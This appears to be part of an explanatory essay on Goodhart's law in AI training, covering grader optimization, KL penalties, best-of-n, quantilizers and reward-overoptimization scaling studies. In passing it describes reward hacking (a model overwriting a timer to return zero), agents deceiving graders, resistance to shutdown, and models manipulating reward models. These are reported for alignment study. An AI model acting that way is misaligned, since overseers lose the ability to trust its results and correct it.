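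Much of this dispute matters less for Goodhart's law than it seems to. Turner distinguishes a system that pursues the reward signal for its own sake from one that finds an unintended way to score well, for example by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. The two can be hard to tell apart. A commenter on Turner's essay described a model that was asked to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. The commenter thought this looked like tampering with the reward. Another replied that the timer was only an input to the reward function, as a camera would be.

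Either way, the measured time fell but the function ran no faster. A network can exploit its proxy without representing it as a goal, or at all, because training strengthens whatever happened to score well. The distinction still affects how developers should respond. If they knew that a system cared about reward itself, they would at least know its goal, and protecting the reward function from interference would become more urgent.

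### Agents that search for what a grader likes

The best-known criticism of argmax reasoning concerns the trained agent's own decisions. Turner and Garrett Baker made it in 2022 against a design that appears in many proposals for safe AI, in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor is motivated to find plans with high scores. Suppose the designers want diamonds, and the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. An actor that works exactly as intended is motivated by the estimates rather than by diamonds, so it would favor a plan that fools the grader into an absurdly high estimate.

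Turner and Baker call this grader optimization, and they define a grader-optimizer as an agent that mainly or only optimizes the grader's output. Somebody who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader but is not a grader-optimizer. They would be one if their only aim in life were to find the plan they would rate as most fun, and they might then benefit from studying which thoughts produce high ratings. The problem can arise even if the agent doesn't interfere with any physical device. The grader can be a purely mathematical function, such as how highly Einstein would rate a plan after long thought, and the agent will still search for inputs that the function rates wrongly.

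Their example is a mother whose child has been misbehaving at school. She can make the child care about working hard and behaving well, or about what she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. Children raised in these two ways act alike at first. As they get cleverer, the child who cares about evaluations studies her judgement and finds its quirks. For example, she may overrate time spent near the gym because she has a crush on the gym teacher. In the extreme case, this child finds a meaningless pattern of marks on a blackboard that would make her rating jump from 8 or 9 to 10 million. The child who cares about hard work has no reason to look for such a pattern.

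Turner and Baker describe argmax as a trap because an agent that takes the argmax over all possible plans suffers the optimizer's curse at full strength. It must score every plan, including those that best exploit the scoring procedure. They doubt that the Bayesian correction for the curse would help, since a wide enough search will also find the flaws in the prior. They also think simple goals fare no better than complex ones, because a superintelligent actor could deceive a grader for petting dogs or planting flowers as easily as a grader for human values. This suggests to them that the design is at fault, not the complexity of what people want.

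One objection is that argmax works for some graders. If a grader gives a score of 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 to everything else, an argmax agent will sit and chew gum that way. Turner accepted this and narrowed his claim to say that nobody knows how to build a grader whose top-scoring plan does what people wanted and is also one they could not have specified themselves. This is a much better statement of the problem, because people build capable planners to get plans they could not have written.

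Suppose the graders are a group of people who get 5,000 years to think about each plan. Turner and Baker expect that some plan would contain a sequence of events that impairs them all and makes them return a huge number. A critic objected that sensible graders would spend the first 4,999 years improving their own judgement without looking at the plan, and would return an error if they still felt unsafe. This helps only if the graders recognize the danger every time, because argmax selects a dangerous plan they miss if it scores highest.

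Turner and Baker say explicitly that they are not criticizing the use of a grader in training. Their argument is easy to misread that way because reward models are graders. When developers reward a robot for touching a diamond, the grade changes the robot's network, and the trained robot may care about diamonds, grades, or something else. Turner and Baker's criticism applies only if the robot ends up caring about grades, or if its designers intended it to.

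### How close do real planners come?

An agent cannot compute a true argmax over plans in any rich environment. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ plans, and scoring them all at a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years. A program can check every plan in a game as small as noughts and crosses, but in a rich environment a planner has to leave most plans unexamined, and Turner thinks how it does this matters a great deal.

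In Turner's account, people usually consider about three plans, and most of the selection happens through the habits that bring those plans to mind. People can also reflect on their own thinking and decline to follow a line of thought that they expect to mislead them. Someone who wants diamonds, for example, has good reason not to search through strange arguments if they know that doing so tends to produce false beliefs about diamonds. On this view, argmax is a poor method even for the agent's own purposes, because the agent spends effort searching for deceptive plans and then more effort resisting them.

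Turner's follow-up offers an account of values that explains such an agent. It describes a value as a collection of influences on decisions, each of which becomes active in certain situations. A person who values candy may reach for it when they see it, plan a trip to the shop when hungry, and salivate when they hear the word. They would still value candy if the salivating stopped. Turner calls such influences "nonrobust" and argues that they don't need to be robust, because they direct the agent's search and nothing is searching for the situation that would activate them most strongly. Turner adds that maximizing such a value makes no sense, since it need not produce a number to maximize.

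The account explains how an agent can pursue something competently without being a grader-optimizer, but it is less convincing as a reason to think the agent will be safe. Considering only three plans doesn't by itself make an agent safe, because training may have shaped the habits that generate those plans, strengthening whatever led to high scores over millions of episodes. The number of plans an agent compares when it decides can therefore greatly understate how much selection went into the plan it chooses.

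Other critics argued that the same conflict returns in a different place. If the designers mistook pictures of diamonds for real ones during training and rewarded the agent for making them, the agent would acquire an influence that favours pictures of diamonds. If they rewarded thoughts about making pretty, transparent rocks, which did lead to diamonds at the time, the agent could later fill the world with clear quartz. In both cases, no grader is deceived and the agent acts consistently on its values, but from the designers' point of view it has still found a place where their proxy differs from their true objective. Losing one of the many influences that make up a value may be harmless, as Turner says, but acquiring a wrong one is a different kind of error.

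The parable has a similar gap because it assumes that the mother managed to instil a love of hard work. She might instead have produced a child who loves difficult challenges, and who signs up for harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. That child is not trying to deceive anyone, but its intelligence still makes things worse. A fair comparison of the two designs must include how likely each is to go wrong while the mother is instilling the values, a question the original argument sets aside.

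Turner's defence is that imperfect values are far less fragile than imperfect graders. People whose values differ slightly can still love their children or study hard for an exam, whereas a single badly overrated plan is enough to ruin an argmax agent. This seems right when values differ in strength or emphasis. It fits less well when the agent has learned a concept that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere, as with the quartz. The agent then uses its capabilities to pursue the wrong concept, and its skill at avoiding self-deception also protects that concept.

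An agent can also mislead itself without meaning to. In one reply, the child who values hard work reads some popular neuroscience, concludes that brain surgery would reduce distraction, and asks a friend to operate. Turner grants that such mistakes can happen and says only that the child isn't looking for them. The risk then depends on how common dangerous ideas are among those a capable thinker will come across. People fall into cults and destructive ideologies fairly often, sometimes while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI system that did as much thinking as a whole society would come across many more such ideas, and it could adopt one without being a grader-optimizer.

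### Pressure towards harder search

Some critics suspect that developers will have to use argmax to stay competitive, because a system that searches harder for good plans would beat one that holds back. Turner thinks exhaustive search would make a system less competitive, because it wastes effort on plans that the searcher wrongly rates highly. Estimates about the distant future are also noisy, so a planner that always picks the highest one is partly selecting for noise, and practical algorithms often use a softer rule.

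A softer selection rule can still give nearly the same result as argmax. Softmax, which Cross and colleagues' optimizer uses, weights each option by e^(k × score). With k = 1 and two options, the better-scoring option has a 73 percent chance of being chosen if it leads by 1, and a 99.995 percent chance if it leads by 10. A softmax agent that rates staying switched on far above shutting down will therefore resist shutdown almost as reliably as an argmax agent would. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the top portion of a base distribution, are a more deliberate attempt to keep some of the benefit of search without optimizing to the extreme.

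The remaining reply is that, to surpass human performance, AI systems need a process that repeatedly improves on its own output, and that the known examples either are argmax planners or share their problems. Imitation alone gives roughly human performance, and random exploration is slow. The standard example of a self-improving process is AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and other board games. It searches for better moves than its network proposes on its own, trains the network to predict the search results, and repeats the cycle.

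This reply originally came with a prediction that policy gradients would be too inefficient to take a system much beyond human imitation. That prediction has held up poorly, since reinforcement learning has taken language models well past imitation in mathematics and programming. More generally, a cycle of improvement can approach a maximum even if no single step computes one. AlphaZero examines only a tiny fraction of possible games, yet it plays far closer to the best possible level than that fraction would suggest. This does no harm in chess, because the rules define winning exactly and the proxy is the true objective. If a reward model replaced the rules, the same cycle would keep getting better at scoring well on the reward model.

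The maximum is therefore an idealization in all three places, and an argument that depends on the literal maximum doesn't apply to a system that stops well short of it. But Turner and Baker's case doesn't establish how much damage an optimizer does before it reaches the maximum. That depends on where true value begins to fall and whether anything stops the optimizer before then.

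## What does limiting the distance from the starting policy do?

Developers who limit the distance from the starting policy no longer want the policy with the highest expected proxy score. They want the best trade-off between that score and the divergence it costs, and this problem has an exact solution. In the usual version they choose a number β > 0 and maximize

J(P) = E_P[r] − β D(P‖Q).

Here Q is the starting policy, P is the new policy, r(x) is the proxy score of output x, and E_P is the average over outputs drawn from P. The number β is the penalty, in units of proxy score, for each nat of distance from Q. At β = 0.1, a policy 2 nats from Q must score at least 0.2 higher than Q on average to offset the penalty.

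The best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r(x)/β) and rescales the results to add up to one:

P*(x) = Q(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ Q(x) e^(r(x)/β).

Cross and colleagues' optimizer follows the same rule, with k = 1/β. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula for P* gives r(x) = β ln(P*(x)/Q(x)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into J makes the terms in Q cancel, which leaves

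J(P) = β ln Z − β D(P‖P*).

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest at P = P*.

The same policy also maximizes the average proxy score under a fixed limit on distance. If P* lies K nats from the starting policy, no other policy within K nats can have a higher average proxy score, because it would then have a higher J too. Lowering β therefore gives the highest average proxy score available at each distance P* reaches.

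Real training only approximates this curve, because gradient descent may not find P* and the network may be unable to represent it. Many developers stop training early instead of using a penalty. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty yields more proxy reward than early stopping at a given divergence, but not more true reward.

### Reweighting as Bayesian updating

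*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the starting policy as a prior, e^(r/β) as evidence, and P* as the posterior. This reading is literal when the proxy r is the logarithm of a probability. For example, a policy might give two replies equally often, and a classifier might rate them 90 percent and 30 percent likely to be inoffensive. If r is the logarithm of that rating and β = 1, the reweighted odds are 0.9 to 0.3, so the new policy gives the first reply 75 percent of the time. Bayes' theorem gives the same probability that a reply is the first one, given that it is inoffensive.

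A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. The classifier's ratings count twice at β = 1/2 and ten times at β = 0.1. Counting them twice has the same effect as two independent classifiers agreeing, and it raises the first reply's share to 90 percent.

Korbak and colleagues think the Bayesian view explains why the penalty is there. Without the penalty, the optimal language model would produce only its highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They also point out that this view separates the failure of choosing the wrong target distribution from the failure to reach the target.

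Goodhart's law mostly concerns the choice of target, and even perfect inference gives a wrong posterior when the evidence is misleading. A careful Bayesian would trust a high score less if the output were unlike anything the annotators compared, but the factor e^(r/β) gives equal scores equal weight, however reliable they are. The method's only safeguard is the prior, which is the starting policy and gives unusual outputs a low initial probability.

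### Argmax is the end of the same family

How long that caution lasts depends on β. For any two outputs x and y,

P*(x)/P*(y) = (Q(x)/Q(y)) × e^((r(x) − r(y))/β).

When β is very large, the last factor is close to 1 and the policy stays close to the starting policy. As β goes to zero, the factor grows without limit whenever x has the higher score. Even a slightly higher proxy score then outweighs any rarity under the starting policy, and the policy approaches argmax selection.

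The divergence at that end point is −ln Q(x*), where x* is the highest-scoring output Q can produce. If Q is uniform over N options, the divergence is ln N nats, which is 6.9 for a thousand options and 46 for the 10²⁰ plans in the earlier example. Doubling the number of options adds only 0.69 nats.

Argmax is therefore a definite distance from the starting policy, and in a small space that distance is short. A budget of 10 nats doesn't restrict a search over 20,000 equally likely options, because the maximum is only 9.9 nats from the start. Whether a budget keeps a policy from reaching the maximum depends on how improbable the top-scoring output was under the starting policy.

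### A three-output example

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example of a policy that can give three answers to a prompt. The good answer has a true value of 0.9, the mediocre one 0.6, and a trick answer 0.4. The proxy puts 60 percent of its weight on true value and 40 percent on a spurious feature that is strong in the trick answer. The good answer's proxy score is 0.62, the mediocre one's is 0.48, and the trick answer's is 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest. But the starting policy gives the trick answer only 2 percent of the time, and each of the others 49 percent.

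Applying the formula for P* at several values of β gives these results:

| β | KL from start (nats) | Probability of trick answer | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.622 | 0.850 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
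| Argmax | 3.91 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

True value peaks at 0.862, near β = 0.034 and 0.60 nats. It drops below its starting level at about 1.1 nats, less than a third of the way to argmax.

The rise comes from the mediocre answer losing probability. Its proxy score is 0.14 below the good answer's, so even a mild reweighting nearly eliminates it. The trick answer scores only 0.02 above the good one and starts out 24.5 times less likely, so the two become equally likely only when e^(0.02/β) reaches 24.5, at β = 0.00625.

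Differentiating the average true value under P* shows that, as 1/β increases, this average changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true value and proxy score under the current policy. A small amount of optimization therefore helps if the two are positively correlated among the starting policy's outputs. In Gans's example that correlation is 0.88, so the proxy would look excellent when tested on ordinary samples. But the covariance changes as the policy moves. It reaches zero at 0.60 nats, and after that every further gain in proxy score lowers the average true value.

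The proxy score does not show when the true value starts to fall. Between β = 0.02 and β = 0.01, the average proxy score rises by 0.003 while the true value falls by 0.066.

A value of β that is safe for one proxy can be harmful for another. If the trick answer scored 1.0 instead of 0.64, even β = 0.1, the mildest setting in the table, would raise its probability to 59 percent and cut the average true value to 0.58. The proxy and the true value would still be positively correlated under the starting policy. The protection a penalty gives depends on how large the proxy's errors are on rare outputs, which is why heavy-tailed error is a serious threat.

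### The distance of best-of-n

Best-of-n has no β, but the same measure applies to it. Let u be an output's percentile rank by proxy score among the starting policy's outputs, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw has a uniformly distributed rank. The highest of n draws has a rank with density nu^(n−1), so best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by that factor. The divergence is the average of ln(nu^(n−1)) over the winners. The average of ln u among them is −1/n, which gives

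D = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the formula is exact if every output has its own score and the scores vary continuously, because then no two draws tie. A language model with a finite set of possible responses can draw the same response twice, which also counts as a tie, so the formula is an upper bound in that case.

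Researchers had often treated ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) disproved this with a starting policy that has only two outputs, each with probability one half. Best-of-n can at most choose the better output every time, so its divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64.

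They also prove that if no output has a starting probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 64 and a δ of one in a million, this bound is 0.008 nats. The formula is therefore very accurate for long responses, which seldom repeat word for word, but it can be far off for one-word answers.

In Gans's example, best-of-4 raises the true value to 0.84 at a distance of 0.47 nats from the starting policy, compared with the 0.64 nats given by the formula. Best-of-64 lowers the true value to 0.54 at 2.4 nats. A trick answer with a 2 percent chance on each draw has a 73 percent chance of appearing at least once in 64 draws, and best-of-64 selects it whenever it appears.

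Best-of-n belongs to the same family as P* if no draws tie. Its factor nu^(n−1) is proportional to e^((n−1) ln u), so it is the optimal policy for a proxy equal to ln u, with β = 1/(n − 1). Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so raising the trick answer's score from 0.64 to 1.0, which did so much damage under the penalty, doesn't affect it.

### How much can K nats buy?

If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy that stays within K nats of the starting policy can raise the average true reward by at most σ√(2K). Aouad and colleagues prove this for a model in which the responses' true rewards are drawn independently from the same normal distribution and the starting policy chooses without any information about them.

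The proof uses the identity for J(P) from the start of this section. Because D(P‖P*) is never negative, J(P) is at most β ln Z for any score r. With β = 1 this says that

E_P[r] ≤ D(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[e^r].

Now let the score be t(G − μ), where G is the true reward and t is any positive number. For a normal distribution, the last term is t²σ²/2. A policy within K nats therefore satisfies

t × (E_P[G] − μ) ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

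Dividing by t bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for every t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The argument doesn't use the proxy, so neither a better proxy nor a better training method can raise the gain above this limit.

The limit is 2σ at 2 nats and 4σ at 8 nats, so doubling the possible gain takes four times the budget. Choosing the best of 64 responses by true reward uses 3.17 nats and gains about 2.34σ on average, against a limit of 2.52σ.

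Optimizing the true reward itself with a KL penalty reaches the limit exactly. The best policy's rewards have the same normal distribution as the starting policy's, shifted up by σ²/β, at a divergence of σ²/(2β²). This helps explain why average reward in practice rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence, a question Korbak and colleagues left open. This relationship doesn't follow from the Bayesian view alone, but it does follow when scores are normally distributed.

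With an imperfect proxy, the gain is smaller. If the proxy and true reward are jointly normal with correlation c, the best policy for the proxy raises the true reward by cσ√(2K). When signal and noise have equal variance, as in the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, c is about 0.71. As long as c is positive, the true reward keeps rising as the distance grows. The square-root bound is only an upper limit on the gain, and the true reward can fall only when the rewards depart from this pattern, as with Gans's trick answer.

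Mroueh's version of the bound limits losses as well as gains, for any reward whose tails under the starting policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. For such a reward, a policy 8 nats from the starting policy can be at most 4σ worse on average, however bad the proxy. This protection depends on the tail assumption, which catastrophic risks may well violate. A disaster that is extremely rare under the starting policy but extremely harmful gives the true reward a heavy lower tail, which an estimate of σ from ordinary samples would not reflect.

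Aouad and colleagues derive a second ceiling from the amount of training data. If there are M comparisons and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to each prompt, the gain is also at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). The comparisons give no information about responses outside them, so choosing one of those responses gains nothing on average. If M is 300,000 and p is one in a thousand, the ceiling is about 3.6σ, the same as for a budget of 6.4 nats, and a larger budget cannot increase the gain beyond that. Like Marklund and colleagues' first theorem, this result assumes independent rewards, so it leaves out generalization.

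### Quantilizers

A KL budget limits the average change in log-probability, which still lets a few outputs become vastly more likely. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the q-quantilizer, an agent that limits the change for every action separately. It ranks actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. In MIRI's description, the base might be a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. With q = 0.1, the agent then acts as a human would in the best 10% of cases, as judged by its utility function.

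The guarantee concerns costs that the utility function leaves out. Let c(x) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of action x, and let Q be the base distribution. A quantilizer selects each action in the top fraction q with probability Q(x)/q and never selects the others. (If an action straddles the boundary, only part of its probability counts as being in the top.) The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost under Q, even if the designer knows nothing about c.

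For example, suppose human traders have a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a market crash that costs a billion dollars, so the expected cost is $1,000 a year. A 0.01-quantilizer based on their behaviour has an expected cost from crashes of at most $100,000 a year, even if crashes are very profitable and its utility function counts only profit.

Taylor also showed that no other strategy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. A hidden cost might fall entirely on one action, so to keep the guarantee for every possible cost, an agent must never make any action more than 1/q times as likely as under the starting policy. The best it can do within that limit is to raise the highest-rated actions to 1/q times their original probability, in order, until the probabilities add up to 1, which is quantilizing.

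A quantilizer's KL divergence from the starting policy is at most ln(1/q), or 2.3 nats for q = 0.1. A KL budget of the same size is a much weaker limit on rare harmful actions. If the starting policy takes a harmful action with probability one in a million, the 0.1-quantilizer takes it with probability at most one in 100,000. A policy limited only by a 2.3-nat budget could take it about 20 percent of the time if the action's proxy score were high enough.

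Best-of-n has a guarantee of the quantilizer's type, because its factor nu^(n−1) never exceeds n. Best-of-64 multiplies expected hidden cost by at most 64.

Quantilizing also does well in Gans's example. At q = 1/2, the top half contains all of the trick answer's 2 percent and 48 of the good answer's 49 percentage points, so the agent gives the good answer 96 percent of the time. Its average true value is 0.88 at a KL divergence of 0.67 nats, which is better than the KL penalty achieves at any β. But at q = 0.02 it gives the trick answer every time. q has to be large compared with the share of bad actions that the utility function overrates, and the designer usually doesn't know that share.

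Repeated decisions weaken the bound. An agent that quantilizes ten decisions separately, with q = 0.1 each time, can make a particular sequence of ten actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as the base distribution would. If some harm needs all ten steps, the guarantee is almost useless. Quantilizing over whole sequences keeps the factor at 10, but the agent must evaluate complete plans in advance. MIRI lists repeated games as a weakness, along with situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

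### Where would a safe starting distribution come from?

All these guarantees are relative to the starting distribution. Multiplying a negligible risk by 100 may be acceptable, but multiplying a risk of one in a thousand by 100 gives one in ten.

Human behaviour is the usual candidate for the base. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to trust it when the person whose actions form the base also writes the reward function. That person may forget some possible failures, but is unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make. Common harmful actions then get low scores, and the quantilizer's bound keeps rare ones fairly rare.

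The argument is reasonable for tasks that people already do, but it has two weak points. The more practical one is that nobody has the distribution of human actions, only a model trained to imitate it. If people take some disastrous action once in a trillion decisions and the model takes it once in a million, a test of a few thousand samples will almost certainly miss the difference, and the quantilizer's bound applies to the model's rate. A language model trained on internet text has also learned from fraudsters and propagandists, so its distribution differs from a careful employee's.

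The other weakness is limited capability. To produce results that the starting policy achieves once in a billion tries, a quantilizer needs q of around one in a billion, and the bound then allows hidden harm to be up to a billion times as large as under the starting policy. Limiting the distance is most useful when the starting policy produces good outputs fairly often and harmful outputs that the proxy overrates much more rarely. There may be no reason to expect this for a task that no human has accomplished.

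Marklund and colleagues start from a different distribution in their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent starts from a uniform choice among the best uninformed policies, which are the ones that achieve contemporary value. The agent then maximizes

λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(P‖P₀),

where P₀ is the starting distribution over policies and λ is the optimization pressure, equivalent to 1/β.

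Marklund and colleagues assume that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that one of the best uninformed policies is better than another in the actual environment. They prove that for any limit on information, however small, some proxy within that limit and some pressure λ > 0 together give more than contemporary value. The covariance rule makes this plausible, because a proxy with even a little information about which policy is better can correlate positively with true value at the start, and a small enough pressure then produces a small gain.

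This result is an important counterpart to their theorem on argmax selection, because a proxy far too crude to maximize safely can still be useful under light optimization pressure. But it shows only that some proxy helps at some level of pressure. It gives no reason to think that a developer's actual proxy would help, and it doesn't establish how large the gain is or at what pressure it disappears.

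Even light optimization can reduce true value if the proxy and true value are negatively correlated under the starting policy. If Gans's policy began with the trick answer at 40 percent and the other two at 30 percent each, the covariance would be negative, and true value would fall from 0.61 as soon as optimization began. Developers can check for this by scoring samples from the starting policy with both the proxy and a more trustworthy judge. A positive correlation shows that the first small step will help, but developers would need to measure again as optimization continues to find out how long the benefit lasts.

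## What happens to true reward as optimization moves away from the starting policy?

Gao and colleagues measured how long optimizing a proxy remains beneficial. Their setup followed that of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant trained to follow instructions using human demonstrations and preferences. In most experiments, the starting policy was a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on demonstrations. The gold reward came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses and marked the response with the higher gold reward in each pair as preferred. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the other 10,000 to test the proxies.

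Gao and colleagues then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n, using n as high as 60,000 (about 10 nats), and separately with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small. Most PPO runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold reward to a standard deviation of 1.

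With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. This pattern appears only in averages over many prompts. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", scored by a proxy with 12 million parameters. A single draw gave a muddled answer about mussels, with a gold reward of −0.52. Best-of-10 selected "A sponge", the right answer, with a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold reward of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected a pothole, which had a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model makes mistakes too, so a high gold reward doesn't always mean a good answer.

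### Two formulas for the curve

Gao and colleagues plot the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. If R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, their formulas are

R(d) = d(a − b d) for best-of-n, and

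R(d) = d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b are positive, and they differ between methods and proxies.

The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted their results up to n = 60,000 well. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing the full curves, though it also extrapolated well when they fitted its constants to only the early part. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. They tried versions with a finite slope there, but those either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

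Both peaks follow from setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and the gain there is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b − b ln d. This is zero when ln d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1),

where the gain is b times d.

The table below applies the formulas with made-up constants: a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, and a = 0.625 and b = 0.25 for reinforcement learning.

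| KL from start (nats) | d | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 36 | 6 | out of reach | 1.06 |
| 100 | 10 | out of reach | 0.49 |

With best-of-n, true reward peaks at 4 nats, which takes an n of about 148. Three quarters of the peak gain is reached by 1 nat, or about best-of-6. The gain would fall back to zero at 16 nats, but that would take 24 million samples per prompt. With reinforcement learning, true reward peaks at d = exp(1.5) = 4.48, or 20 nats, with a gain of 1.12, and the gain falls back to zero at about 148 nats.

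Some proportions in the two formulas don't depend on the constants. The gain in true reward falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence under the best-of-n formula, and at e² times (about 7.4) under the reinforcement learning formula. Both curves are also fairly flat near the peak. If the formulas hold, a developer who stops at half the peak's KL divergence keeps 91 percent of the maximum gain with best-of-n and 95 percent with reinforcement learning. Going to twice the peak's KL divergence leaves 83 and 92 percent.

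### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold rewards and allowed more optimization before the gold reward declined. For best-of-n, both constants changed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy size, and only b fell as the proxies grew. The peak is very sensitive to b because b appears in the exponent of the formula for its location. In the made-up example, lowering b from 0.25 to 0.2 moves the peak from 20 nats to 70 and raises the maximum gain from 1.12 to 1.67.

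More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to improve. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons gave no higher gold reward than training on them once. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons did much better, which suggests that the proxies had been limited by the amount of data rather than the amount of training.

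Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy did not find the proxy's mistakes sooner, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

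Gao and colleagues also tested an explicit KL penalty in reinforcement learning. The policy settled closer to its starting point, but the gold reward at any given distance was the same as without the penalty, an effect they called "akin to early stopping". The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent versions, which slows its drift from the starting policy even when the explicit penalty is zero.

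Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, got a compatible result in an independent version of the experiment. With a single reward model and noisy labels, they had to raise the penalty to 0.2 to eliminate the decline, which considerably reduced the final gold reward. A strong penalty can prevent overoptimization by ending useful optimization early. A penalty of 0.01 was enough when they also trained several reward models and lowered a response's score when the models' scores for it diverged.

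Developers can also collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model partway through. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, but they worked out what their formula implies. Suppose developers cover a total distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, and suppose that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up. Each stage then gains (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)), and the total is

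d(a − b ln d + b ln k).

Retraining therefore adds b d ln k. At the peak of the made-up example, four stages would add 1.55 to a gain of 1.12. The formula can't hold for large k, because it would predict unlimited gains from tiny stages near the starting policy, where its slope is wrong. In the formula, retraining also doesn't change the part of the loss that a represents.

### Why does the gold reward fall?

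Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. Regressional Goodhart with normal noise only makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy, so they attribute the difference between a and the proxy's slope to it. It doesn't explain why the gold reward falls, and they attribute most of b to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers may always be better in the proxy's training comparisons, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

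This interpretation is plausible, and it fits the finding that b falls as reward models get larger and presumably more robust. But the experiments don't isolate either cause, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could also produce a decline. The interpretation is less natural for reinforcement learning, because a in that formula is the gain at a distance of 1 nat rather than a slope.

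They also warn against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning moves much further in KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward also starts to decline at a larger distance. When they plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. A policy can move a long way without affecting either score, for instance by changing harmless habits of wording, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. A peak at 4 nats for best-of-n therefore gives no reason to stop a reinforcement learning run at 4 nats.

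They also warn about adversarial Goodhart, in which a model strategically manipulates the reward model. They did not think their models were capable enough to do this, and they expected that the trends might break down for models that were. Their models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the warning applies more strongly now.

### Training directly on preferences

Some training methods have no separate reward model, and their results decline in the same way. The best-known, direct preference optimization (DPO), rearranges the formula for the optimal penalized policy to express the reward of a response as β ln(P*(x)/Q(x)) plus a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt. DPO treats β ln(P(x)/Q(x)) as the reward implied by the current policy P, and adjusts P until these implied rewards predict the annotators' choices. The constant cancels because the Bradley–Terry model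 uses only differences between rewards.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 pairs of summaries and seven values of β. As a stand-in for the true objective, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

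For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With the loosest constraints, models did best about a quarter of the way through one pass over the data, then got worse. Rafailov and colleagues repeated the test for DPO and SLiC with another model and a dataset of conversations, and found the same trend.

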